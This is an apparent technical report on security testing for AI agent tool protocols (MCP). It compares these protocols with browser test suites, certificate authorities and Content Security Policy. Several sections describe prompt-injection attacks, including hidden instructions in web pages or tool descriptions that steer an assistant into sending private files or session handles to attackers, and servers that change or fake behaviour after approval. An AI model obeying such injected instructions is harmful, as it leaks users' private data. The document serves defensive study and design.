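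The proportion of failures also depends on what the researchers counted. In March, AgentRFC reported failures in 20 of 21 properties, or 95%, whereas AgentThread reported failures in 30 of 43 obligations, or 70%. The lower figure may reflect the 12 positive controls among the 43 obligations rather than any improvement in the specifications. These controls check, for example, that the bridge doesn't fabricate a login. If all 12 passed, 30 of the other 31 obligations failed.

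The study is limited to pairs because larger groups would take TLC much longer and make it harder to see which step caused a failure. However, some faults need three servers. For example, a host might connect a calendar server that returns invitations from strangers, a notes server that returns only Ben's own notes, and a chat server that can only send messages. An attacker could steal the notes if all three were connected, but not with any two. Without the chat server, the attacker can't get anything out, without the calendar server, they can't give instructions, and without the notes server, there is nothing private to steal.

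The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. In a March post on tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) adopted the idea and concluded that the risk is a property of the whole session, not of any single server.

### Who could own the rule

Zheng and colleagues also recorded who is responsible for each security control and whether an SDK enforces it. They made 35 such records for four of the protocols and found 32 gaps. In 18 of these, the specification assigns the duty but the SDK has no mechanism for carrying it out. This makes developers more likely to make mistakes, but such a gap isn't necessarily a violation, because the duty usually belongs to a host or a server, whose developer may have fulfilled it without the SDK.

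The researchers found that no protocol assigns responsibility for combinations. MCP is a partial exception for servers that share a host, because the architecture chapter of its specification describes the host as the part that controls interactions between servers and enforces security boundaries. However, the description contains no MUST or SHOULD, so a host that does not control these interactions breaks no rule in that chapter.

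The host is the natural choice because it sees the calls to every server. It could enforce a fairly simple rule by recording whether each conversation has taken in untrusted content and whether it has read private data. Once both are true, the host would block any call that could send data out, or ask the user first. In Ben's case, the first fetch brings in untrusted content and the lease is private data, so the host would stop the second fetch.

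Unlike the choice of permissions for a task, this rule depends only on what has already happened in the conversation, so a monitor can enforce it without interpreting Ben's request. But it also interrupts legitimate work. If Ben wants to compare his lease with two web pages, he may have to approve the second one. Maloyan and Namiot point out that complete isolation would prevent tasks such as reading a settings file with one server and then querying a database with another. Their proposed extension to MCP instead asks the user before data crosses from one server to another.

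*MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a simpler scheme by Tim Kellogg. Developers label a tool red if it can expose the agent to hostile instructions and blue if it can do something an attacker shouldn't be able to trigger. The agent then avoids mixing the colours. Ben's fetch tool arguably deserves both labels, since it reads strangers' pages and can send data to any address. A strict version of the scheme would exclude it even without the file server.

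Both rules need reliable labels, and MCP doesn't yet supply them. A server can attach four hints about a tool's behaviour: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether it deals with the outside world. None marks private data. A proposal from GitHub and OpenAI staff would add labels for trust and sensitivity, but it was still a draft in April 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*. The group reviewing it can only make recommendations.

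A dishonest server can also give false hints about its tools, so clients must not rely on hints from servers they don't trust. The Model Context Protocol recommends network controls or sandboxing where someone needs a guarantee. A server test could still help, for example by calling a tool marked read-only and then checking for changes.

### Testing the host or the gateway as a whole

A tester has to run both servers to find Ben's problem, because it can't be detected from one server alone. The official suite already simulates a server to test a client. With two simulated servers, a tester could put a hidden instruction in a page on the fetch server and a random string in a private file on the other, then ask the host to summarize the page. If the string reaches the fetch server without the user's approval, the host has failed, and the tester can detect this from the messages alone.

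Testing the rule is safer than only searching for the string, because a model might encode or paraphrase the string. A script takes the place of the model, as in the earlier test of approval prompts. It reads the page, reads the file and then requests an outside address, and the host has to stop that last call whatever the address contains.

Testing the host also avoids the need to test every combination of servers, which would be impossible. The 41,924 servers in Arcade's survey form about 879 million pairs, and even more groups of three. A host that applies one rule to every tool with a given label needs one test for each kind of label, rather than one for each pair of servers. The result then depends on the labels being correct and on the host's settings. A user who switches off approval prompts is running a configuration that the tester didn't examine.

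Companies often route their agents' calls through a gateway, a program between the hosts and the servers, and a tester could examine the gateway instead. The July 2026 revision requires web requests to name the method and the tool in their headers, which, according to Model Context Protocol, lets gateways route and count calls without reading the message body. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a setup at GitHub in which the MCP server can only read, a separate job with its own permissions handles writes, and a gateway controls which tools an agent can see.

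A gateway has less information than a host because it doesn't receive the user's request or any calls to tools built into the host, such as a command line. Without sessions, it may be unable to tell which calls belong to the same conversation unless the host adds an identifier. It could treat all of Ben's calls in a day as one conversation, but then a web page he read in the morning would restrict what his assistant can do in the evening.

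Tests of whole hosts have already found large differences in security. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) compared seven applications that use MCP by planting malicious instructions in tool descriptions. Claude Desktop had strong safeguards, while the code editor Cursor was highly susceptible to attacks in which one tool influences the use of another. Both products have probably changed since March 2026. All seven use the same protocol, so a test of their messages alone could have given them the same score.

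## What happens when a tool or the specification changes after approval

*ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing MCP tools, describes a wallpaper program that a user approves once. Its developer later changes it to also search the user's documents for financial terms and upload what it finds. The name and version number stay the same, so nothing triggers a new approval request. Security researchers call this a rug pull.

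A test result can go out of date in the same way, because it records how one version behaved on one day under one set of rules. How much of the result remains useful depends on what has changed since:

| What changes | What the old test still shows | What needs a new test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The server's code | Only how the old code behaved | Everything the server does |
| A tool's description | The server's token checks, if its code is the same | How models use the tool |
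| The specification | Conformance to the version tested | Rules added since then |
| The model in the host | The host's message handling and fixed barriers | How often the model obeys hidden instructions |

The operator of a remote server can replace its code at any time, and users won't notice because they don't install anything. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, also lists attacks through the libraries a server depends on. These attacks change the server's behaviour without its developer editing anything.

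A new tool description can change what an assistant does even if the server's code stays the same, because the model reads the description when it chooses a tool. Even well-meant changes to tools can affect how well a model performs. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) altered the tools of 123 servers in ways developers commonly do and gave 12 models the same tasks before and after. Scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models are now out of date, and the benchmark measured usefulness rather than security, but the results suggest that a host tested with last month's tools may behave differently with this month's.

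### How often tools change

Liu and colleagues also examined 9,273 past versions of 515 servers. Between the first and latest versions, developers modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

Data from the official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers, cover more servers in less detail. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found 21,643 servers there in August 2026, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. About half of those 8,900 (4,547, or 21% of all servers in the registry) had changed their advertised description, software packages or web addresses.

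Kraishan found that 40.6% of the multi-version servers changed "silently": their identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Most of these changes were probably rewording, since the description changed far more often than anything else and the registry limits it to 100 characters. A more serious finding is that 370 servers moved to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan expects most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

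Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that three-quarters of the entries never changed. In a typical month, 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions changed. An approval may remain accurate for months for many servers, but registry data can't confirm this because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. A tool can change completely while its server's entry stays the same.

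### How the authorization rules changed

A server can also fall behind without changing at all. MCP has had five versions, and each new one has changed the authorization rules. The table combines the history in Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, with Model Context Protocol's own list of changes:

| Version | Authorization rules |
| --- | --- |
| 5 November 2024 | None |
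| 26 March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth |
| 18 June 2025 | Clients must name the server for which they want a token |
| 25 November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves through a document at a web address, and servers can request more scopes as the work requires |
| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer's name when a login reply includes it, and must not reuse credentials with another authorization server |

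Suppose a developer released a mail server in August 2025 that followed every rule then in force, and never updated it. Since July 2026, servers must answer a new request for the versions and features they support, and must state how long clients may reuse a copy of the tool list. The mail server does neither. It still conforms to the June 2025 text, so a certificate that names that version would be accurate. But a buyer who reads only the word "certified" would not know which current rules the server doesn't follow.

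Most of the authorization rules added in July 2026 apply to clients. A host that hasn't changed since 2025 may therefore need retesting more urgently than a server unchanged for just as long, at least for the login attack described earlier, in which a client sends a login code to the wrong party.

### Twelve months' notice

Until 2026, the Model Context Protocol project had no fixed procedure for retiring parts of the protocol. In March 2025, for example, it added a way to send several messages in one batch, then removed it in June. Its *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, adopted with the July 2026 version, defines three states for features. An active feature is part of the current specification. A deprecated one still works, but new software shouldn't use it. A removed one is absent from the next version.

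A feature must normally stay in the specification for at least twelve months after the release that first marks it as deprecated, so features deprecated on 28 July 2026 can't be removed in the March 2027 release. After the twelve months, the Core Maintainers still have to decide whether to remove the feature. They can shorten the period to 90 days if the feature can't be made safe in place and either has a published vulnerability or is already being exploited.

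One of the deprecated features is the automatic registration of new clients, which had the most common flaw that Zhou and colleagues found. The exception for urgent risks probably doesn't apply, since authorization servers can restrict the return addresses they accept. So the feature will probably remain available until at least the second half of 2027.

The policy gives notice of removals but not of new requirements, so a release can still add a MUST that existing products don't meet. It also came too late for some of the largest changes. The July version removed sessions and the opening handshake without first deprecating them.

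Developers may miss the notice, too. Tier 1 SDKs must mark deprecated features in their code, but Model Context Protocol acknowledges that developers who don't use an official SDK or read the changelog get no warning. Someone who rarely updates an SDK could also skip every version that contained the warning. The maintainers considered putting a warning in the protocol's messages but left that for a separate proposal.

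### Who has to do the work after July 2026

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, objects that the July version moves security work from the protocol to the people who build and run servers. Kale's main example is the handle, an identifier that now replaces the session, as in the earlier shopping basket example. Because the handle is a string in the conversation, an attacker who gets the model to reveal it, or to use a different one, could reach somebody else's basket.

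A session identifier was also a string, but it travelled in a message header, outside the model's context. Model Context Protocol (2026) presents the change as an advantage, because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another. That visibility also exposes the handle to hidden instructions.

A stolen handle is useless to anyone else if the server checks that the handle's owner is the user named in the access token. Checking every request this way also fits Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation better than relying on a check made at the start of a session. But Kale is right that the server's developer has to write this check. The project recommends it but doesn't require it, so a developer can update a server to the July version, pass every conformance test and still leave the baskets open to someone with a stolen handle.

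### Asking again when a description changes

The simplest defence against an altered description is to record the approved one and compare. A cryptographic hash makes this easy. It is a short string calculated from a text, and even a one-letter edit produces a different string. A client or gateway can use it as follows:

1. When the user approves a tool, the client calculates a hash of its name, description and input schema and stores it.
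2. Each time the client receives the tool list, it calculates the hash again.
3. If the hash is different, the client blocks the tool, shows the user what changed and asks for approval.

This procedure, called pinning, catches every altered description before the model reads it, because the client receives the description first. Kraishan also recommends pinning the server's host name and software package, which would reveal moves like those of the 370 servers.

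MCP doesn't require any of this. A proposal to add it, SEP-1766, was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026). Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification includes such a fingerprint, calculated from the tool's description and schema. The July version of MCP makes pinning easier to implement because a server's tool list no longer varies between connections.

Pinning produces many false alarms. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* gives the example of a routine update, from version 1.4.2 to 1.5.0, that rewords three descriptions and changes the hash just as an attack would. It suggests sending changes with a new version number to an approval queue, and raising an alarm only when the description changes and the version doesn't. An attacker can avoid the alarm by raising the version number, although somebody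 would still have to approve the change. If reviewers see mostly harmless rewording, they may start approving everything.

The greater weakness is that a hash of the description does not detect changes to the code, so the wallpaper program could start uploading documents without changing its description. Pinning also does not protect against a description that was malicious from the start.

Special hardware can help a client check what code a server on someone else's machine is running. CoBrowser's *attestable-mcp-server* runs in a protected part of the processor, which produces a certificate of the program running there. The client receives the certificate when it connects and can check that the program matches the published source code. This would reveal a secret replacement, but somebody still has to read the source code to know whether it is safe.

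### Signed statements when a server is admitted

Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes a check on the server's identity before the first call. Metere's company, Enclawed, sells an agent platform that includes the mechanism, first described publicly in May 2026. It works like this:

1. Somebody whose key the host trusts signs a short document. It names the server, its publisher and its version, and states how sensitive the data it handles may be.
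2. The server publishes the document at a standard web address.
3. The host downloads it and checks that the signature is valid, that the signer's key hasn't expired and that the signer may vouch for this level of sensitivity. The level must also be high enough for the data involved. If the document lists permitted web addresses, the server's has to be among them.
4. Before each call, the host also checks that the tool is on a list approved for that server.

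The host therefore blocks any tool added after approval and any impostor without a valid signature. In Metere's tests, it refused all 27,025 unapproved tool names that a language model invented to get past the list. Any program that accepts only exact matches should do this, so the result is little evidence of how the host would handle harder attacks.

An approved tool can still change. The signed document contains a version number, but none of the host's checks compares it with the running software. The document also contains no hash of the tools. Metere calls the result a point-in-time guarantee and leaves later changes to a separate monitor.

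The scheme also needs servers to take part. Google's Gmail server publishes no such document, so Metere designed the scheme to let an Enclawed agent use that server by relying on Enclawed's own signed file and skipping the check of the server's statement. Metere argues that only a common standard would persuade servers to publish these documents. The paper's acknowledgements mention a companion proposal, number 2809 in the MCP repository, but the paper still lists submitting the design to the maintainers as future work.

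### Testing a live tool again

A tool's behaviour can change while its description stays the same, so somebody has to call the tool to find the change. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing a tool's replies with its earlier ones. At approval, the program sends a range of valid inputs and stores the replies, leaving out parts that always vary, such as the time. Later it secretly picks some of those inputs, sends them again and rejects the tool if the replies differ too much.

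The researchers applied this to 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their answers even though their version numbers stayed the same. Three of these changed after the researchers reinstalled the same version, perhaps because installation brought in newer libraries. A changed answer isn't necessarily a fault, but a client that checks only the version number would have missed all seven changes.

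Random checks work well for changes that affect many inputs. If a change affects 5% of inputs, 64 random inputs have about a 4% chance (0.95⁶⁴) of all missing it. If it affects one input in 10,000, such as emails that mention a particular company, the chance of missing it is over 99%. In the researchers' experiments, two altered tools passed every time because none of the stored inputs triggered the change.

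This method also can't detect anything that leaves the reply unchanged, such as a mail tool secretly forwarding a copy of each message it sends. It only compares a tool's current behaviour with its behaviour at approval, so if the tool was already compromised then, its bad behaviour becomes the standard for later checks.

### How long a fault can last

On 10 January, a tester makes all 36 calls to the invented mail server from the earlier example, which has 12 operations, and the server passes. On 20 March, the developer rewrites the token check and introduces a mistake that lets a read-only token delete messages. The descriptions haven't changed, so the pinned hashes still match, and the signed statement is still valid. The tester returns on 10 July and finds the fault.

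The January result was accurate for 69 days and wrong for the next 112. Other schedules would have found the fault sooner or later:

| Schedule | First check after the change | Days exposed | Days exposed if withdrawal takes two weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly | 10 January of the next year | 296 | 310 |
| Retest in July | 10 July | 112 | 126 |
| Monthly | 10 April | 21 | 35 |
| Daily | 21 March | 1 | 15 |

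If a change is equally likely on any day, the average exposure before a check is half the interval between checks, or about six months for yearly checks, 15 days for monthly ones and half a day for daily ones. Moving from yearly to monthly checks therefore removes most of the exposure, but going from monthly to daily helps much less if hosts then take two weeks to stop using the server.

Yearly testing takes 36 calls a year, monthly testing 432 and daily testing 13,140. The calls use few resources, but the tester needs a mailbox where it is safe to delete and send messages. A dishonest developer might recognise that mailbox and make the server behave well only there.

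All these figures assume that the test can detect the change. If the developer had instead made the server secretly forward copies of outgoing mail, all 36 calls would produce the same results as in January, so the server would pass the July test and every daily check.

### Expiry dates and revocation lists

An expiry date limits how long an old approval can mislead people, even if nobody looks for a fault. A 90-day approval issued on 10 January would end on 10 April, 21 days after the mail server changed. An expiry date helps only if hosts stop using servers with expired approvals and renewal requires a new test.

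Checking expiry dates isn't enough to find outdated approvals, because a tool can change before its approval expires. Bharti checked 18,543 verdicts from an automated scanner that judges servers by their registry descriptions. In 747 cases, the current description differed from the version the scanner had judged, but only 13 of those verdicts had expired. Comparing hashes of the descriptions found all 747. About half had been out of date from the start, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry.

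Bharti therefore recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, which would mean about 39 checks a day across the whole registry. Regular sweeps of every entry would cover new servers and anything missed. A monthly sweep would take about 630 checks a day, and a weekly one about 2,700. These figures are only for checking short registry descriptions, and testing the tools themselves would take far more work.

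A revocation list names approvals that somebody has withdrawn early. Somebody still has to find the fault, but hosts can then learn of it quickly. If the July tester put the mail server on a list that hosts download every day, hosts could block the server within a day instead of waiting for the approval to expire. Metere's design doesn't yet include such a list or an expiry date for each signed statement. It does set expiry dates for signers' keys, but a signer may use one key for many servers, so withdrawing the key would affect all of them.

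Hosts also need a rule for when they can't reach the list. If they carry on without it, an attacker who blocks the download can keep a withdrawn server in use. If they stop, a failure at the operator could disable every tool that depends on the list.

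## The web: public test suites and browsers that refuse connections

The web uses two mechanisms to get independently written software to follow shared rules. Browser makers run a common test suite that no browser is required to pass, and browsers block or warn about websites that lack a valid certificate.

### Shared tests without a certificate

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes many of the web's standards but doesn't certify browsers. Under the process described by W3C (2020), a working group has to show experience of implementation and interoperability before its text becomes a finished standard. Under W3C's *HTML 5.2* criteria, the group also had to explain beforehand how it would show this. Groups usually look for two independent implementations of each feature. A later revision of the process removed one approval stage but kept the requirement, according to PPC Land's *W3C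 streamlines web standards process with major document updates*. MCP requires only one reference implementation. A second team working from the same text would help show whether the text is clear.

Early public browser tests worked by embarrassing browser makers. In 2005 the Web Standards Project, a campaign group of web developers, published Acid2, a page that showed a smiling face if the browser followed the standards and a garbled one if it didn't. Acid3 followed in 2008 with a score out of 100, and browser makers competed to reach 100. But each test covered a small selection of deliberately awkward features, so a maker could fix those and leave others broken. Acid3 also became outdated as standards changed. Its author removed some of the checks in 2011, but later browsers that followed newer standards no longer scored 100.

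Browser makers now share a far larger collection called web-platform-tests. An engineer who adds a feature to a browser usually writes a test beside the code, and software copies the test into the shared collection. Outsiders can contribute by copying the collection, adding a test, running an automatic format check and submitting the result for review, according to web-platform-tests. Chromium's *web-platform-tests* describes how tests are copied in both directions between the collection and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Each participating browser company has a similar arrangement, according to Bocoup's *wpt an overview and history*, so a test that a Firefox engineer writes may soon run on Safari's own builds and fail there.

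Browser engineers run the tests as part of their daily work, and the web-platform-tests project regularly publishes results for many browsers. The project isn't backed by any single company, and its participants aren't bound by a contract.

Since 2022, browser makers have also chosen a set of features each year and worked on passing the tests for them. This project, Interop, includes Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and the open-source consultancy Igalia. Its overall score is the percentage of the selected tests that pass in all the major browsers at once. The figures here come from Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2025* (2025), Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026* (2026) and WebKit's *Interop 2025*:

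| Year | Versions tested | Score at the start | Score at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Released browsers | 46% | 95% |
| 2025 | Released browsers | 25% | 95% |
| 2025 | Preview browsers | 29% | 97% |

In earlier years the final score was between 83% and 87%, according to WebKit's *The success of Interop 2024*. During 2025, Firefox rose from 46 to 99 and the preview version of Safari from 43 to 99, while Chrome and Edge started at around 80.

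The group deliberately picks features that some browsers lack or handle badly, so the low starting scores don't mean that browsers were mostly incompatible. It replaces much of its list of features each year. For 2026 it chose 20 areas from more than 150 proposals, and web.dev's *Interop 2026* (2026) describes a public dashboard that tracks pass rates through the year. The scores measure progress on the chosen areas, so they give little information about conformance to web standards as a whole.

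A good score can also be misleading. Mozilla reports that for two features in 2025, a browser could score well on the tests and still behave differently from other browsers. Some tests were missing and others contradicted the standard, usually because somebody had written them to match what one browser already did. Mozilla's engineers delayed the features in Firefox while they reported the problems and got the standards and tests improved. The MCP project sensibly lets the specification override a faulty test, but this rule helps only when somebody notices the fault.

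Browser makers face no threat of exclusion, but they work on these scores because they benefit from passing. Website developers often avoid a feature until every major browser supports it, and users tend to blame the browser when a page looks wrong. The makers also choose the list together, so each has already agreed to do the work.

Those incentives are weaker for security. If a menu appears in the wrong place, users complain, but an MCP server that accepts a token issued for another server works normally for everyone except the victim of an attack. A public score could expose such faults if somebody writes the tests and the companies choosing them don't leave out the ones they would fail.

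### From a label to a warning page

HTTPS is the encrypted form of HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. A site that uses it needs a certificate, a signed file that links its domain name to a cryptographic key. The browser checks the certificate before it requests the page, so it can stop a connection before any private data leaves the computer.

In 2015, 30–45% of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS, depending on the operating system. The share reached 95–99% by about 2020 and has hardly moved since, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). A daily crawl of the million most popular sites, which counts a rarely visited site as much as a busy one, gives a lower figure. In June 2026, 80.3% of the sites that responded redirected visitors to HTTPS, according to Report URI's *10 years of watching the web*.

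Pressure from browsers was only one cause of the rise. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit issuer, began offering free, automated certificates in 2015. According to HTTP Archive's *Security*, an annual survey of the web, 52.6% of sites now use one. Many hosting companies also switched HTTPS on for their customers. The separate effect of browser warnings is hard to estimate.

Chrome has labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure" since 2018. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google no longer considers the label enough because users often overlook it, it never appears for a brief redirect over HTTP, and it comes too late, after the browser has connected. In October 2026, Chrome therefore started asking all users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site.

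Google waited until the warning would be rare. In an experiment Thompson and colleagues describe, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Chrome also doesn't repeat the warning for sites the user visits regularly. In 2015, when more than half of page loads were unencrypted, the same setting would have produced far more warnings, and many users might have switched it off.

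### Who may issue certificates

Encryption is of little use if an impostor can get a certificate for somebody else's site. Companies and nonprofits called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser accepts them only from issuers on an approved list, called the root store. The staff who maintain such a list run a root programme.

The rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers vote on the Baseline Requirements. These specify, for example, how an issuer must check that an applicant controls a domain. The rules have force because the root programmes adopt them; the Forum itself can't remove an issuer from a browser. The Chrome Root Program requires issuers to follow the latest version of the Baseline Requirements and can restrict or remove those that don't.

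To join Chrome's list, an issuer submits its audits, its written practices and some test websites through a database that several root programmes share. Chrome Root Program's *Apply for inclusion* also requires that an issuer's value to Chrome's users exceed the risk of trusting it, which leaves Google a lot of discretion to reject issuers even when their paperwork is good.

Outside auditors examine each certificate issuer every year. Between audits, issuers must publicly report their own violations, even minor ones. Let's Encrypt reported that it missed a June 2026 deadline for adding a statement about Chrome's policy to its written practices, even though staff had been tracking the deadline. That August, SECOM, a Japanese issuer, reported a more serious complaint from Google. SECOM had signed a certificate that linked two of its own issuing keys, and the link made Chrome trust another company's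 issuing keys without Google's permission. This resembles the combination faults in agent protocols, because the harm came from a new connection between existing parts.

Public logs provide a check that doesn't depend on the issuer's honesty. Under Certificate Transparency, each new certificate goes into logs that anyone can read and nobody can edit without detection. The log returns a signed timestamp, and since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack one. A bank can search the logs for its own name and find any certificate it didn't request. The logs make it hard to use a false certificate in secret for long, though they can't prevent one from being issued.

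Certificates also expire sooner than they used to. In April 2025 the Forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime in stages to 200, 100 and then 47 days, according to Encryption Consulting's *Understanding Chrome's Root Program Policy v1.8*. Report URI found that 77.4% of certificates already last 90 days or less. Short lifetimes limit how long a bad certificate works, even in a browser that is never notified that it was withdrawn. They are practical because software renews most certificates automatically.

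### DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate issuer that had passed its audits. In July 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's domains, which somebody used to intercept the Gmail traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month and revoked some certificates, but it didn't warn the browser makers. The fraud became public in late August, after an Iranian user asked online about a warning from Chrome. Chrome could detect the false certificate because it had a built-in list of the keys that Google's own sites used, much like the pinned tool descriptions discussed earlier.

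Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated DigiNotar, found outdated software, weak passwords and no antivirus protection on critical servers. The audits had not led anyone to fix these faults. The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate authorities within days, and it went bankrupt in September. Dutch government services, which also depended on its certificates, had to replace them in a hurry.

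Symantec was much harder to remove because it was one of the largest issuers. In 2015, Google found in the public logs a certificate for its own domain that Symantec staff had issued as a test. In January 2017, a researcher searching the logs found more certificates that the domains' owners hadn't authorized. Investigators found that Symantec had let outside companies approve applicants without properly supervising those companies, and Google eventually questioned at least 30,000 certificates. Years of audits had not exposed the extent of the problem. Chrome stopped accepting the older Symantec certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October, about a year after Google settled on the plan. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

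Entrust lost its place among trusted certificate issuers in 2024 without any break-in. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Ristić (2024), in *Entrust in Trouble*, traces persistent problems back to 2020. Entrust once issued about 26,000 certificates without a required web address, then declined to revoke them by the deadline. Its chief executive said the events behind Google's decision had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. That may be true of the missing address, but browser makers depend on issuers to revoke dangerous certificates within days, and an issuer that won't do so for a harmless fault gives them little reason to expect it in an emergency.

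Timestamps in the public logs let browsers cut off Entrust more gently than DigiNotar. Chrome kept accepting Entrust certificates logged by 11 November 2024 until they expired, and showed a full-page warning for later ones. Apple set its cut-off at 15 November and Mozilla at 30 November, according to DigiCert. A company could still choose to trust Entrust on its own network. The cut-offs mattered more than any fine would have, because few websites would buy a certificate that triggers warnings in the main browsers.

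Outsiders exposed most of these faults. Recently another outsider, a security researcher, told Google that the private keys of eight issuing certificates belonging to another issuer, eMudhra, had been compromised. Auditors check procedures and a sample of past records, so they can easily miss an intrusion or a rare error. The root programmes are trying to make audits more informative. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) introduces detailed reports on issuers' internal controls. Proposed rules from CCADB, the root programmes' shared database, would also require audit statements to disclose how the auditors chose their samples, for audit periods that begin on or after 15 January 2027.

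Browser makers can also change the rules for every issuer at short notice. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting one common type of issuer key from 15 March 2027, as part of a move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. That gives website operators 102 days to replace certificates that depend on such keys. By comparison, the MCP project normally gives at least twelve months' notice before it removes a feature.

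### A least-privilege rule that browsers enforce

Certificates concern a site's identity. Content Security Policy (CSP) is much closer to least privilege, because it lets a site restrict what its own pages can do.

Content Security Policy (CSP) defends mainly against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets code to run in other people's browsers as though it belonged to the site. For example, an attacker might post a product review in an online shop with a script hidden in the text. If the shop fails to remove the script, it runs in the browser of every customer who reads the review and can act on their accounts. With CSP, the shop sends the browser a list of the places scripts may come from, and the browser blocks scripts from anywhere else.

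Browsers implemented the rule, but most websites wrote policies that didn't protect them. Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, searched a Google index of about 106 billion pages and found policies on some 1.7 million hosts. Many sites shared the same text, so the researchers reduced these to 26,011 distinct policies. A program then checked each one for known ways around it:

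| Policies | Number | Share the program could bypass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 94.72% |
| Active policies meant to restrict scripts | 22,425 | 94.68% |
| Those without an obviously unsafe setting | 2,437 | 51.05% |

The most common fault was a setting called `unsafe-inline`, which 87.63% of the script-restricting policies used without a safeguard. It permits scripts written directly into the page, including the one in the attacker's product review.

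Even careful policies failed if they trusted the wrong domain. Some servers return a script that includes text from the request. If the shop approves the domain of a mapping company that runs such a server, an attacker can request a script that contains the attacker's command, and the browser runs it because it comes from an approved domain. Of the 15 domains that policies most often approved for scripts, 14 had this kind of weakness. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the program could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length.

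Weichselbaum and colleagues also report that 99.34% of hosts with CSP got no protection from it against cross-site scripting. That figure is less useful for judging how well developers write policies, because about a million of the hosts belonged to five e-commerce applications. The program looked only for bypasses it could find automatically, so the figures for distinct policies are probably too low. A weak policy fails to protect a site that has another fault, but it doesn't create a hole by itself.

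Developers had good reasons for choosing weak settings. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) cites a finding by Steffens and colleagues that 86% of sites needed `unsafe-inline` because JavaScript on their pages added more inline code. A stricter policy would have broken those pages. Another problem was that some lists of approved domains contained expired or misspelled ones, which an attacker could register. Roth, Barron and colleagues found such lists when they studied the history of 10,000 highly ranked domains.

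Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed replacing the list of domains with a nonce, a secret code that the site generates afresh for each page and attaches to its own scripts. The attacker can't guess the code, so the browser blocks the injected script. Ten years later, a minority of policies use one:

| Measurement | Sites with CSP | Policies with `unsafe-inline` | Policies with a nonce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
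| HTTP Archive, 2025 | 21.9% | 92% of those with a script rule | About 20% of those with a script rule |
| Report URI, June 2026 | 20.8% | 46.8% of all policies | 24.7% of all policies |

The two figures for `unsafe-inline` don't contradict each other, because they have different denominators. Many policies don't restrict scripts and serve other purposes, such as stopping other sites from displaying the page inside their own. Browsers also ignore `unsafe-inline` in some policies that contain a nonce. Even if they ignored it in every such policy in HTTP Archive's data, about 72% of the policies with a script rule would still contain the setting and have no nonce. Neither survey repeated the 2016 bypass test, so it isn't clear how much overall protection has improved.

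*You Get What You Sample* (Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino, 2026), a larger crawl, found faulty settings for blocking injected content on 14.69% of 24.8 million hosts. That percentage includes all hosts, most of which probably have no policy to get wrong. Among the 10,000 most popular domains, the share was 28.49%, perhaps because more of them try to use Content Security Policy (CSP).

Report URI, which sells a service for monitoring these policies, sees the same pattern across ten years of data. Protections that a hosting company can switch on for its customers spread quickly, while those that each site has to configure stay weak. But CSP can work for an organization that configures it. According to Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting*, cross-site scripting fell from 30% of Google's payouts for reported bugs in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023, after Google adopted CSP widely. Google made other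 changes to its software in those years, so CSP may not account for the whole drop.

The hypothetical mail server from earlier has the same weakness as these websites. It can pass every conformance test even though its "full" scope allows every action, just as a browser can correctly enforce a policy that allows every inline script.

### What carries over to agent tools

The most popular hosts have some of the power of browsers, because a developer whose MCP server doesn't work in a few of them loses many potential users. This is why some people want MCP clients to refuse non-conforming servers. A host could check simple rules when it connects, for example by sending a protected server a request without a token and checking that it replies with a 401. The audience rule is harder to check this way because the host would have to send a token meant for another server, and if the token were real,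 a dishonest server could keep it and use it.

Timing would also be a problem. Chrome made its warning the default when HTTPS already carried at least 95% of page loads on most systems. Zhou and colleagues found no authentication on 40.55% of live MCP servers, so a host that warned about all of them would train its users to click through the warnings. The history of HTTPS suggests first making compliance easy, through SDK defaults and hosting companies, and later refusing connections to servers that still don't comply.

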